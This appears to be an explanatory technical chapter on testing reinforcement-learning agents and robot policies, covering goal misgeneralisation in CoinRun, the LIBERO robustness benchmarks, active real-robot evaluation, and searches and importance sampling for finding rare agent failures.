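An agent that misses a moved coin may simply have stopped playing well. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the CoinRun image, which causes a failure of capability instead of a change of apparent goal. To distinguish the two, a tester needs to record what the agent reaches, as well as whether it succeeds:

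| Measurement | Seeks the intended goal | Pursues the proxy | Has lost the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when goal and proxy coincide | High | High | High or low |
| Reaches the goal when they are apart | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reaches the proxy when they are apart | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

An agent that does well when goal and proxy coincide can lose its skill when they are separated, because the change itself may confuse it. The last row is therefore essential. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted it as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and as goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin but reached the end.

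They also propose a formal criterion that does not require the tester to name the proxy in advance. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some square, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over many possible goals or rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if reward is low in the new environment and the goal-seeking explanation makes the paths more probable on average than the device explanation does.

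Langosco and colleagues tried the criterion on four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid. In the middle columns, a lower number means that the explanation makes the path more probable:

| Path | −log P, goal-seeker | −log P, device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
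| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The criterion correctly treats the path to the old location as goal-directed and the random path as a loss of skill. But the researchers generated all four kinds of path themselves, so this result checks the formula rather than the behaviour of trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose. In most games, counting arrivals at the goal and at a suspected proxy is far more practical.

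### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalised the two columns of the CoinRun table into a classification of levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true return more than C below the best possible. Only distinguishing levels can train the agent to stop pursuing the proxy.

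Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose that returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy can lose nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. For example, if 1% of the levels are distinguishing, the policy gives up at most 0.01 of average return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no greater than ε, it may stop at the proxy-pursuing policy. In deployment, if a share β of the levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss exceeds βC.

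The alternative is to minimise the highest expected regret over all distributions of levels. If policies can observe the whole level, at least one has zero regret on every level. Any policy whose highest expected regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has an expected return within ε of the best possible on every distribution of those levels, even if levels that distinguish the intended goal from the cues were rare at first. This guarantee assumes that training can include such distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

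The researchers tested these predictions in three maze games, with α set to 0, 1 and values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One was the game with cheese in the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in non-distinguishing levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones, so the agent could open at most three chests in either. With random sampling, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game.

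The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game. The difficulty of separating the goal from the proxy also depends on how the proxy appears in the agent's input. In the dish game, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy.

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than random sampling in the other two games, as it did in the corner game. The most robust method, ACCEL with exact regret, stores high-regret levels and edits them to make new ones. It largely prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. But exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers calculated with a separate program. When ACCEL had to estimate regret from the agent's own results, it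 did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. There were so few chests that agents seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the estimates were unreliable. If training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the problem only when its edits could create some.

A low return on distinguishing levels could also mean that an agent was incompetent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further checks. First, they tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels, where the agents did well in every condition except the key game with only distinguishing levels in training. Second, they scored the agents by the proxy on distinguishing levels, although the proxy had never earned a reward in training. They counted visits to the corner or the dish, and in the key game they measured the average number of keys an agent was carrying. An agent can use at most three keys. The proxy scores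 were high where the true return was low and fell as the true return rose, which matches the "pursues the proxy" column rather than the one for lost skill.

### Predicting an agent's goal from its training

If agents chose proxies unpredictably, a tester would have to try every pair of cues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. They used PPO to train 298 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The 190 different training programmes each had one or two stages of 3 million steps, and some included a second, unrewarded object.

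Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach, and tested all 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). This model does not allow circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

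Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. In the yellow gem experiment, by contrast, the agent followed colour. Preferences also varied within this study. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects. The gem result therefore doesn't support a general rule that agents follow colour.

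To predict these choices, Brown and Young built a model with ten variables, the same as the number of colours and shapes. They fitted 57 numbers that all the agents share. Most of these determine a table K, which describes how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If all values start at zero, training on goal g gives object x the value

v(x) = (1/τ) · (x·K·g) / (g·K·g)

Here x and g are lists of zeros and ones that mark each object's features, and τ, fitted at 0.698, determines how strongly the agent pursues its trained goal. If an agent trains on red crosses and is then offered a blue cross and a red diamond, the published K gives the cross a value of 0.90 and the diamond 0.42. The probability of each outcome is proportional to e^v, where v is its value, and reaching neither object has a value of 0. The predicted probabilities are 49% for the blue cross, 31% for the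 red diamond and 20% for neither.

A second stage starts from the values left by the first and changes them only enough to raise the new goal's value to 1/τ. Features from the first goal can therefore keep their value, as they did in the real agents. If the goals share a feature, the new goal already has some value, so its other feature gains less, as also happened in the real agents.

The researchers measured the gap between predicted and observed choices as a loss, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

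| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Based on the last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Based on all stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Values fitted separately to each agent's choices, feature by feature | 0.125 |

The last row uses the agents' observed choices, so it is a limit on how well a model of this type could do. Earlier stages clearly matter, but knowing their order barely improves the predictions. The full model correctly predicted the favourite in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored runs that reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but the loss was almost the same, 0.153, on training programmes they had held out. When they fitted the model only to one-stage agents, its loss on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

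Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with only one random seed. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. It needed data on many agents' choices before it could predict the choices of others. At present, such a model could suggest which cues to test first in a similar environment, but it can't replace testing them.

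### When training leaves the goal open

If training rewards the coin and the right end equally, an agent that chooses the right end is not obviously making an error. Armstrong and colleagues say that the data in such cases don't contain enough information to identify the intended goal. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the term "misgeneralization". For example, it argues that primates who invent contraception are not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they were never pursuing that concept. Similarly, an agent that runs right may never have had a concept of seeking coins to misapply.

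Some replies to that essay defend the term. One compares it to a programmer saying that software "did the wrong thing", where the standard is what the programmer intended. Another says that the goal is only a description that predicts the agent's behaviour. "Seeks the coin" was accurate in training and stopped being accurate when the coin moved. On this reading, using the term implies nothing about what the agent represents internally.

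The objection applies more to some experiments than to others. In the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is an error unless someone specifies which was intended. Langosco and colleagues therefore call it goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. In CoinRun, the reward function settles the matter because it rewards reaching the coin wherever it is, but the agent had no evidence of this. In Keys and Chests, the agent had some evidence of what was rewarded, because it had collected many keys in training and never received a reward until it opened a chest.

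The result is useful even if the objection is entirely correct. The test with the moved coin shows that training did not settle whether the agent should seek the coin or move right, and that the agent moved right. This refutes the claim that the agent had learned to seek coins, whoever is to blame. If the coin will also be at the end of every level in use, the difference has no practical effect. Otherwise, the designer needs to supply the information about the intended goal that training lacked.

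Identifying the intended goal can take little information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore, without reward, 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and going right, and could show a person an example image of each. Choosing between them takes one bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, up from 59.13%. The algorithm is proprietary to the company where several of the researchers worked, and they report results for only this game.

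## Moving objects in robot tasks

Testing a robot arm usually takes longer than testing a maze agent, because someone has to place the objects before each trial. The task variables are physical quantities, such as a block's position or a table's height, and the tester has to decide how much to change each one.

Many recent robot policies learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning (RL). They learn to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without any reward. An interventional test works the same way for both kinds of policy because it only needs a trained policy to run. The failure rates may not carry over from one kind to the other, because an RL agent tries its own actions during training and can encounter object positions that no demonstration contains.

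### Separate ranges for training and testing

In CausalWorld, the simulated benchmark of Ahmed and colleagues, a robot with three fingers moves blocks to fill a goal shape. The tester can set gravity, friction, colours, the robot's joint positions and link masses, the size, mass and position of each block, and the goal. Of the eight benchmarks that the researchers compared, only CausalWorld offered do() interventions. It divides the values of each variable into two ranges, A and B, for example:

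| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block side length | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Block's distance from the centre | 0–11 cm | 11–15 cm |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |

A tester can check whether an agent copes with heavier blocks by training it with every variable in A, then testing it with the mass drawn from B and the other variables still in A.

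Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with the RL algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3. Some agents trained on one unchanging task, some with a new goal position and orientation in every episode, and some with all variables changing at once within A. The researchers then gave each agent 12 tests of 200 episodes. Each test drew certain variables at random and kept the others at their default values.

In the task of pushing one block to a goal, agents trained on the unchanging task did well when the block started somewhere new, but poorly when the goal moved. The researchers attribute this to exploration, during which the agents pushed the block to many places but the goal never moved. Agents trained with changing goals did well on both tests.

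Agents trained with everything changing at once rarely learned anything, even after 100 million steps. More varied training helped in Amidar, but here it made the task too hard to learn. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents needed more data, or that no single strategy works for every combination of variables, because the agents could not observe all of them.

The score in these tests is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill. This score can be misleading, since no agent learned to stack two blocks, yet agents could score almost 0.5 by pushing the lower block into place. Each test also averages over the positions it draws, so it shows which variable lowers the score but not at which values.

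### Moved objects in LIBERO

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions.

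They moved the objects to other regions of the scene and tested three VLA models, all trained by imitation, with 50 runs on each of 40 tasks. The table gives success before and after the move:

| Group of ten tasks | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 97% → 38% |
| Spatial | 98% → 0% | 97% → 0% | 98% → 20% |
| Object | 99% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 98% → 17% |
| Long | 93% → 0% | 82% → 0% | 93% → 8% |

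(The paper prints π0's average for the Object group after the move as 0, but its ten task results average 2%.)

π0.5 had an overall average success rate of 21%, but few tasks were close to that average. It succeeded in at least 88% of runs on seven of the 40 tasks, and in at most 2% on 28.

On 26 tasks, none of the three models succeeded in more than 2% of runs. Zhou and colleagues kept the new positions physically possible, but did not report a policy that could solve these versions of the tasks. A policy trained on the moved objects, like the benchmark agents that Witty and colleagues trained for Amidar, would show whether the tasks could still be learned.

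The models' movements stayed nearly the same when the researchers moved the target object, removed it, replaced it with another, or changed the instruction to nonsense. This suggests that the models failed because they had memorised a movement for each scene.

How far an object is moved also matters. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 had some success up to 0.4 units. Zhou and colleagues describe such changes as small, but if the units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 0.2 units is 20 cm, which is a long way on a tabletop.

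Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLA models under seven kinds of change. Nine of the models had learned only by imitation. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, started from the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT and then received further training by RL. The table shows success rates for four of the ten:

| Model | Training | Unchanged | Object layout | Camera | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
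| OpenVLA | Imitation | 76.5% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then RL | 97.5% | 76.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

The object layout column combines the effects of adding irrelevant objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two effects, they found that adding objects reduced success only slightly for five of the models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, but moving the target reduced it significantly. The combined figure therefore understates how much moving the target affects these models.

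In another test, the researchers kept the scene the same and changed which object the instruction named. The success rate fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, one model picked up the alphabet soup, which had been the target in that scene during training. As with the moved coin in CoinRun, recording what the policy reached shows that it could still pick things up but went to the wrong object.

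### Whether reinforcement learning helps

RIPT-VLA can be compared fairly directly with OpenVLA-OFT, because its RL stage started from that model. In this stage, the model attempts a task several times, receives a reward only for success, and updates its policy with a variant of PPO. This training barely changed robustness. For each of the seven kinds of change, RIPT-VLA's success rate was within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's.

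A likely reason is that the rewards came from the ordinary tasks, where going to a memorised position still works. The method also discards any starting situation in which all attempts succeed or all fail. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeds 97% of the time on ordinary tasks, so many starting situations would provide nothing to learn from.

Other results are more favourable to RL. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that PPO led to better execution under changed conditions than training on demonstrations, although it was no better for visual changes. The study covered only simulated pick-and-place tasks. *VLA-RFT* (2025) also reports that RL made an imitation-trained policy more robust, in tests that included small and large shifts of objects and goals. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), OpenVLA and π0.5 did better at unseen target positions when trained with PPO and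 additional objectives than with PPO alone.

The factors varied during training may matter more to generalisation than whether the policy learns from rewards or demonstrations. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT by imitation on more than 20,000 additional trajectories from altered scenes. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not vary the robot's starting pose, and success under changes to that pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

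The new data did not include moved targets either, because the researchers made it by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping only the replays that succeeded. A recorded movement still works under different lighting, but if the object has moved, the gripper closes on empty space.

More recent imitation-trained policies have reduced the losses but not eliminated them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success on the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, but notes that its method does not by itself solve the problem of large scene rearrangements.

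### Choosing the next trial on a real robot

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested π0 on a real arm after further imitation training for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright and putting a block in a pot. They varied the object's position on an 11×11 grid, the table height (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the position of one camera (back, right or between the two). After they excluded positions the arm could not reach, the three tasks had 2,331 combinations in total.

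They ran every combination once, at about a minute each, and scored how much of the task the robot completed. When the task was to pick up the block, for example, the robot scored 0.5 for moving within 10 cm of it and 2 for grasping it. They then used the full results to check how well a tester with only 100 trials per task could have predicted the rest.

The method relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score for any combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It fits the surrogate to the results of 30 random trials, then repeatedly runs the trial expected to be most informative and refits the model until the budget runs out. Testers also use surrogate models to find failures in simulation, but the aim here is to predict scores accurately across the whole range.

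One of the surrogates was a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar combinations have similar scores. For combinations x and x′, it measures similarity as

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−the sum over factors of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here σ² is the uncertainty before any trials, and ℓᵢ determines how quickly similarity fades as factor i changes. A small ℓᵢ, which the model estimates from the results, means the score changes quickly with that factor. If only the object's position differs and results have no random error, one trial removes all uncertainty at the position tested, 61% at a distance of ℓ/2, and 14% at a distance of ℓ. The simplest rule is therefore to run the next trial where the most uncertainty remains.

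The best combination in the experiments was an ensemble of four neural networks with a rule called BALD. The networks train on the same results from different random starting weights, and the rule calculates

value of a trial = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the individual networks

If two networks confidently predict failure and the other two confidently predict success, the trial is valuable because it will show which pair is right. If all four make the same uncertain prediction, its value is zero, since the uncertainty may come from randomness that another trial can't remove.

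Choosing trials this way typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100, a useful but modest saving of 20 to 40 minutes per task. Liao and colleagues calculated the saving by replaying recorded results rather than running new trials, and they assumed that the policy behaves the same way each time in the same situation. They also found that random testing was a strong baseline when its results were used in a surrogate model.

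### How far to move each variable

Object position affected the scores most, camera position slightly less and table height least. But Liao and colleagues caution that this ranking depends on how much they changed each factor. They moved the objects about 6 inches from their positions in the demonstrations, moved the camera about 2.5 feet and changed the table height by 1 inch. If they had moved the object only slightly, the policy might have appeared insensitive to its position.

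Dividing the loss in success by distance does not solve the problem. Suppose the three changes lowered success by 30, 20 and 10 percentage points. Object position would rank first by total loss, but the losses per inch would be 5, 0.7 and 10 points, which would put table height first. Success also may not fall evenly with distance, as the sudden failures of OpenVLA and π0 illustrate, and the method cannot be applied to lighting or friction, which are not measured in inches.

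The experiments with π0 give different rankings. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera lowered its score by 78 percentage points and changing the object layout lowered it by only 24, while Liao and colleagues found object position slightly more important. Fei and colleagues tested a published version of π0, while Liao and colleagues first trained theirs further on their own demonstrations. The two groups also made changes of different sizes. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but these included moving the camera up to twice as far away and around the scene by 15° to 75°. *RoboSeed* (2026) also warns that the categories in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty.

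Fei and colleagues assigned the five difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus by counting how many of four models solved each task, from level 1 for all four to level 5 for none. Those models must therefore do worse at higher levels, however far the object or camera moved, so the levels do not provide a common scale for these changes. A tester can avoid this circularity by plotting success against several sizes of change for each variable, or by choosing sizes that match the variation expected in use.

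Whether two changes together do more harm than expected also depends on the scale used. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 72% of runs with a changed layout, 39% with a changed starting pose and 24% with both. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, the last figure would be about 29%. If the losses in percentage points added up, it would be about 14%. The combined result is worse than expected under the first rule but better than expected under the second. Liao and colleagues found that losses in their progress scores roughly added up, but losses in success rates may not.

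### Fixed and varied positions with 24 trials

Kabir, He and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAug*, tested π0.5 on a real arm with the target object either near a position from the manual demonstrations or anywhere in the workspace. They trained three versions by imitation, one on 16 manual demonstrations and two on demonstrations that a robot had generated with varied target positions. The largest set also included irrelevant objects. Each version had 24 trials per condition, three for each of eight target objects:

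| Training demonstrations | Fixed target position | Varied target position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 manual | 6 of 24 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 184 generated | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| 480 generated | 24 of 24 (100%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |

With varied positions, the increase from 2 successes to 23 between training sets is too large to plausibly be luck. It doesn't show that varied positions alone caused the improvement, because the larger sets also contained more demonstrations. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect. The same is true of MT-ACT, a smaller policy that they trained from scratch by imitation, whose successes with varied positions rose from 0 to 8 to 11 out of 24.

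The differences between fixed and varied positions are much less certain. If position made no difference to the version trained on 16 demonstrations, a gap at least as large as 6 against 2 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The other two gaps are smaller. Even 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

With 24 trials per condition, an exact test at the usual 5% level can detect only large effects. If the policy succeeds 12 times with a fixed target, the drop is significant only if it succeeds at most 4 times with a varied one. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 54% to 46% would require about 560 trials per condition, which would take almost 19 hours for both conditions at a minute per trial.

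## Searching automatically for tasks the agent fails

In a failure search, an algorithm uses earlier results to choose each new level, trying to find levels where the agent fails. This differs from a planned sweep, where the tester chooses all the levels before the first run. If a maze agent fails with the cheese in the bottom right corner, a sweep continues to the next square on the list, while a search might try several squares nearby, or leave the cheese where it is and change a few walls.

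A sweep of 168 cheese positions measures the success rate at every position, including those where the agent does well, while a search lists failures but leaves most of the range untested. Searching is most useful for variables with too many values to sweep, such as wall layout. Liao and colleagues also used earlier results to choose each robot trial, but they did so to predict scores rather than to find failures.

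### Mazes that defeat agents with human-level averages

Ruderman and colleagues searched over the structure of mazes in a first-person 3D game. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe the method as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. A derivative-free algorithm needs only the results of running the agent. It does not calculate how a slight change in a wall would alter the reward, a calculation that would make little sense because a wall is either there or not.

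This kind of search typically starts with random mazes, runs the agent several times in each and keeps the mazes with the lowest average reward. It then makes altered copies of those mazes, tests the copies and repeats the cycle. Without repeated runs in each maze, the search may build on one where the agent was just unlucky.

The search found mazes in which the agents had a high probability of failing. Random sampling almost never produces such mazes, according to Kohli and colleagues. The agents still struggled after the researchers removed many of the walls. If an agent still fails when a wall is gone, the failure did not depend on that wall, so each removal leaves fewer features that could explain it. The removals also show that the agents were not failing simply because the mazes were complicated.

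Mazes in which one agent failed also caused failures in other agents, including agents with significantly different architectures. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the agents had in common, such as the kind of maze they trained in, than a quirk in one network's weights.

Because failures transfer between agents, a tester can try levels found with one agent on another. But the results do not rank the two agents fairly, because the search selected levels that the first agent failed. The second agent will tend to look better even if the two fail equally often on other levels.

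### Levels that no agent could solve

If a search minimises the agent's reward and can put walls anywhere, it will tend to produce mazes where the goal is walled off. Checking for a path to the goal can exclude these mazes, but in other tasks the search may still favour levels where even a perfect policy would usually fail.

Searching for high regret avoids this. In this invented example, regret is the best possible success rate minus the agent's own:

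| Maze | Best possible success | Agent's success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Doors that jam at random | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Ordinary maze | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| Simple maze that the agent gets wrong | 100% | 10% | 90 points |

A search for low success would choose the maze with the goal walled off. A search for high regret would choose the simple maze.

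The best possible return on a level is often unknown, so PAIRED, a 2020 method for generating training levels, estimates it with a second agent. A generator network proposes a level, both agents attempt it, and the generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. If the goal is walled off, both agents get zero, and so does the generator. If faster solutions give a higher return, the generator gets the most reward for levels with a short solution that the first agent misses.

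If both agents fail a solvable level, its estimated regret is zero, so the search passes over it. The transfer that Ruderman and colleagues found suggests that such levels could be common, especially if the two agents had similar training. In a maze, the tester can instead calculate the best possible return from the shortest route, without a second agent.

### Predicting failures from the agent's training

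A search that compares rewards works only if some levels score worse than others. This is a problem when failures are very rare and the only result is pass or fail. The simulated humanoid tested by Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a search that began with a few thousand random starting poses would probably produce no falls, leaving no basis for choosing one pose over another.

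Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure. Leave out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very frequently.
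3. Draw a large batch of random starting conditions, calculate the predicted risk of each and run the final agent only on the one with the highest risk.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues drew a new batch of starting conditions for each run to avoid getting stuck on one whose risk the network had overestimated. If the network predicted risk perfectly, repeating the riskiest condition would be the fastest way to see a failure. Each batch contained 10,000 poses for the humanoid or 1,000 track shapes for a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall.

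The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as a median over five agents in each task:

| Method | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The speed-up is smaller when measured in hours, because training the predictor takes time. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, so the search was about 61 times faster overall. For the car, it was 27 times faster.

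The humanoid's starting poses came from successful episodes of another trained agent, so the search could not select poses from which standing was impossible.

The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition x and h on the agent θ. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures for learning g. The predictor's estimate of h for the final agent may be far off, but this error multiplies every predicted risk by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

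Real agents do not follow this model exactly. If the final agent fails in a way that earlier versions never did, the predictor has no examples of it. Simply repeating the conditions that caused old failures may not reveal current ones either. When the researchers tried this on the five humanoid agents, one no longer fell from any of the starting poses that had led to falls in training, though it still fell from others. The predictor did better because it could find new poses that resembled the old failures.

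### Estimating how common a failure is

A failure found by a search may be rare. The search needed about 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, but the humanoid's failure rate was about 1 in 110,000. To estimate the true rate from selected levels, a tester can use importance sampling, which gives less weight to failures on levels that the selection favoured.

Let p(x) be the probability that the test distribution draws level x, and q(x) the probability that the tester selects it. Each failure on level x counts as p(x)/q(x), and each success counts as zero. The estimated failure rate is the average over all runs. If the agent's true probability of failing on x is F(x), that level contributes on average

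q(x) · F(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x) · F(x)

which is exactly what it contributes to the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of q that gives every level where the agent can fail some chance of selection. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the variation is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √F(x). They don't know F, so they use the predicted probability f instead. To select levels this way, they draw one at random and keep it with probability √f(x). This takes no extra runs of the agent, because f comes from the predictor.

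Suppose the humanoid has two kinds of starting pose and the predictor is accurate:

| | Awkward poses | Ordinary poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random draws, p | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of a fall, f | 25% | 0.01% |
| √f | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| p · √f | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Share of selected runs, q | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Weight of a fall, p/q | 0.0298 | 1.49 |

The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.26%. In 1,000 selected runs, the agent would start from an awkward pose about 336 times and fall about 84 times. Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 8.4%, about 32 times the true rate. With weights, these falls count as 84 × 0.0298 = 2.5 falls. Ordinary poses add about 0.1 on average, for a total of 2.6 per 1,000 runs, or 0.26%.

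Random testing would also give 0.26% on average, but 1,000 runs would typically include only two or three falls, so the estimate would vary widely. Random testing would need about 12 times as many runs to be as precise.

Using the square root of f gives ordinary poses enough runs to keep the estimate stable. Selecting levels in proportion to p · f instead would devote 96% of the runs to awkward poses. A fall from an ordinary pose would then have a weight of 26, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether one happened to occur. In this example, that method is exactly as imprecise as random testing.

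An inaccurate predictor does not bias the average estimate over many evaluations, because the weights depend on how the tester selected the levels and not on their true risk. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the risk of some levels, most evaluations will miss the failures on those levels and give a failure rate that is too low, while a few will give one that is far too high. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also running random tests, then using the random result if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests.

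For the car, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability took 750 selected runs or 11,000 random ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 selected runs or 510,000 random ones. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to include every important kind of failure.

The researchers checked the estimates against millions of random episodes. The estimates would not have converged so quickly if the final agents had often failed in ways the predictor missed. This is good evidence that the weak and strong agents failed in similar ways in these two tasks, though other tasks might differ.

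The estimates also helped to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so they could not be ranked against each other. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Simply taking the latest version would have been risky, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

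### Where random testing holds its own

Some search methods find failures more slowly than random testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared their own method, PRT, with random testing and four other methods on agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. The table shows how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

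| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

QD, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz use the rewards from earlier tests to choose new tests, while G-Model trains a generative model to propose them. Random testing had a lower average than all four methods in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft.

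These averages are noisy. The humanoid agent failed 112 times in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, but in the comparison it averaged 1,261. The small gaps between random testing, QD, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz in Lunar Lander could therefore easily be chance. In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed more than four times as many tests as random testing, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

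Lin and colleagues attribute the differences to how well reward predicts failure. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns 500 points, however close the pole came to falling, so reward can't direct the search towards near-failures. In Lunar Lander, the agent earns low rewards from some starting conditions even though it lands safely, which can mislead the search. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, low-reward successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure after only 96 tests.

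The figure of 96 does not include the 2,000 successful random tests that MDPFuzz started from. The Mountain Car agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, so a tester would expect to find about one failure while collecting 2,000 successes. For someone who needs only one failure and has no earlier results to reuse, MDPFuzz would save few tests in this task, if any.

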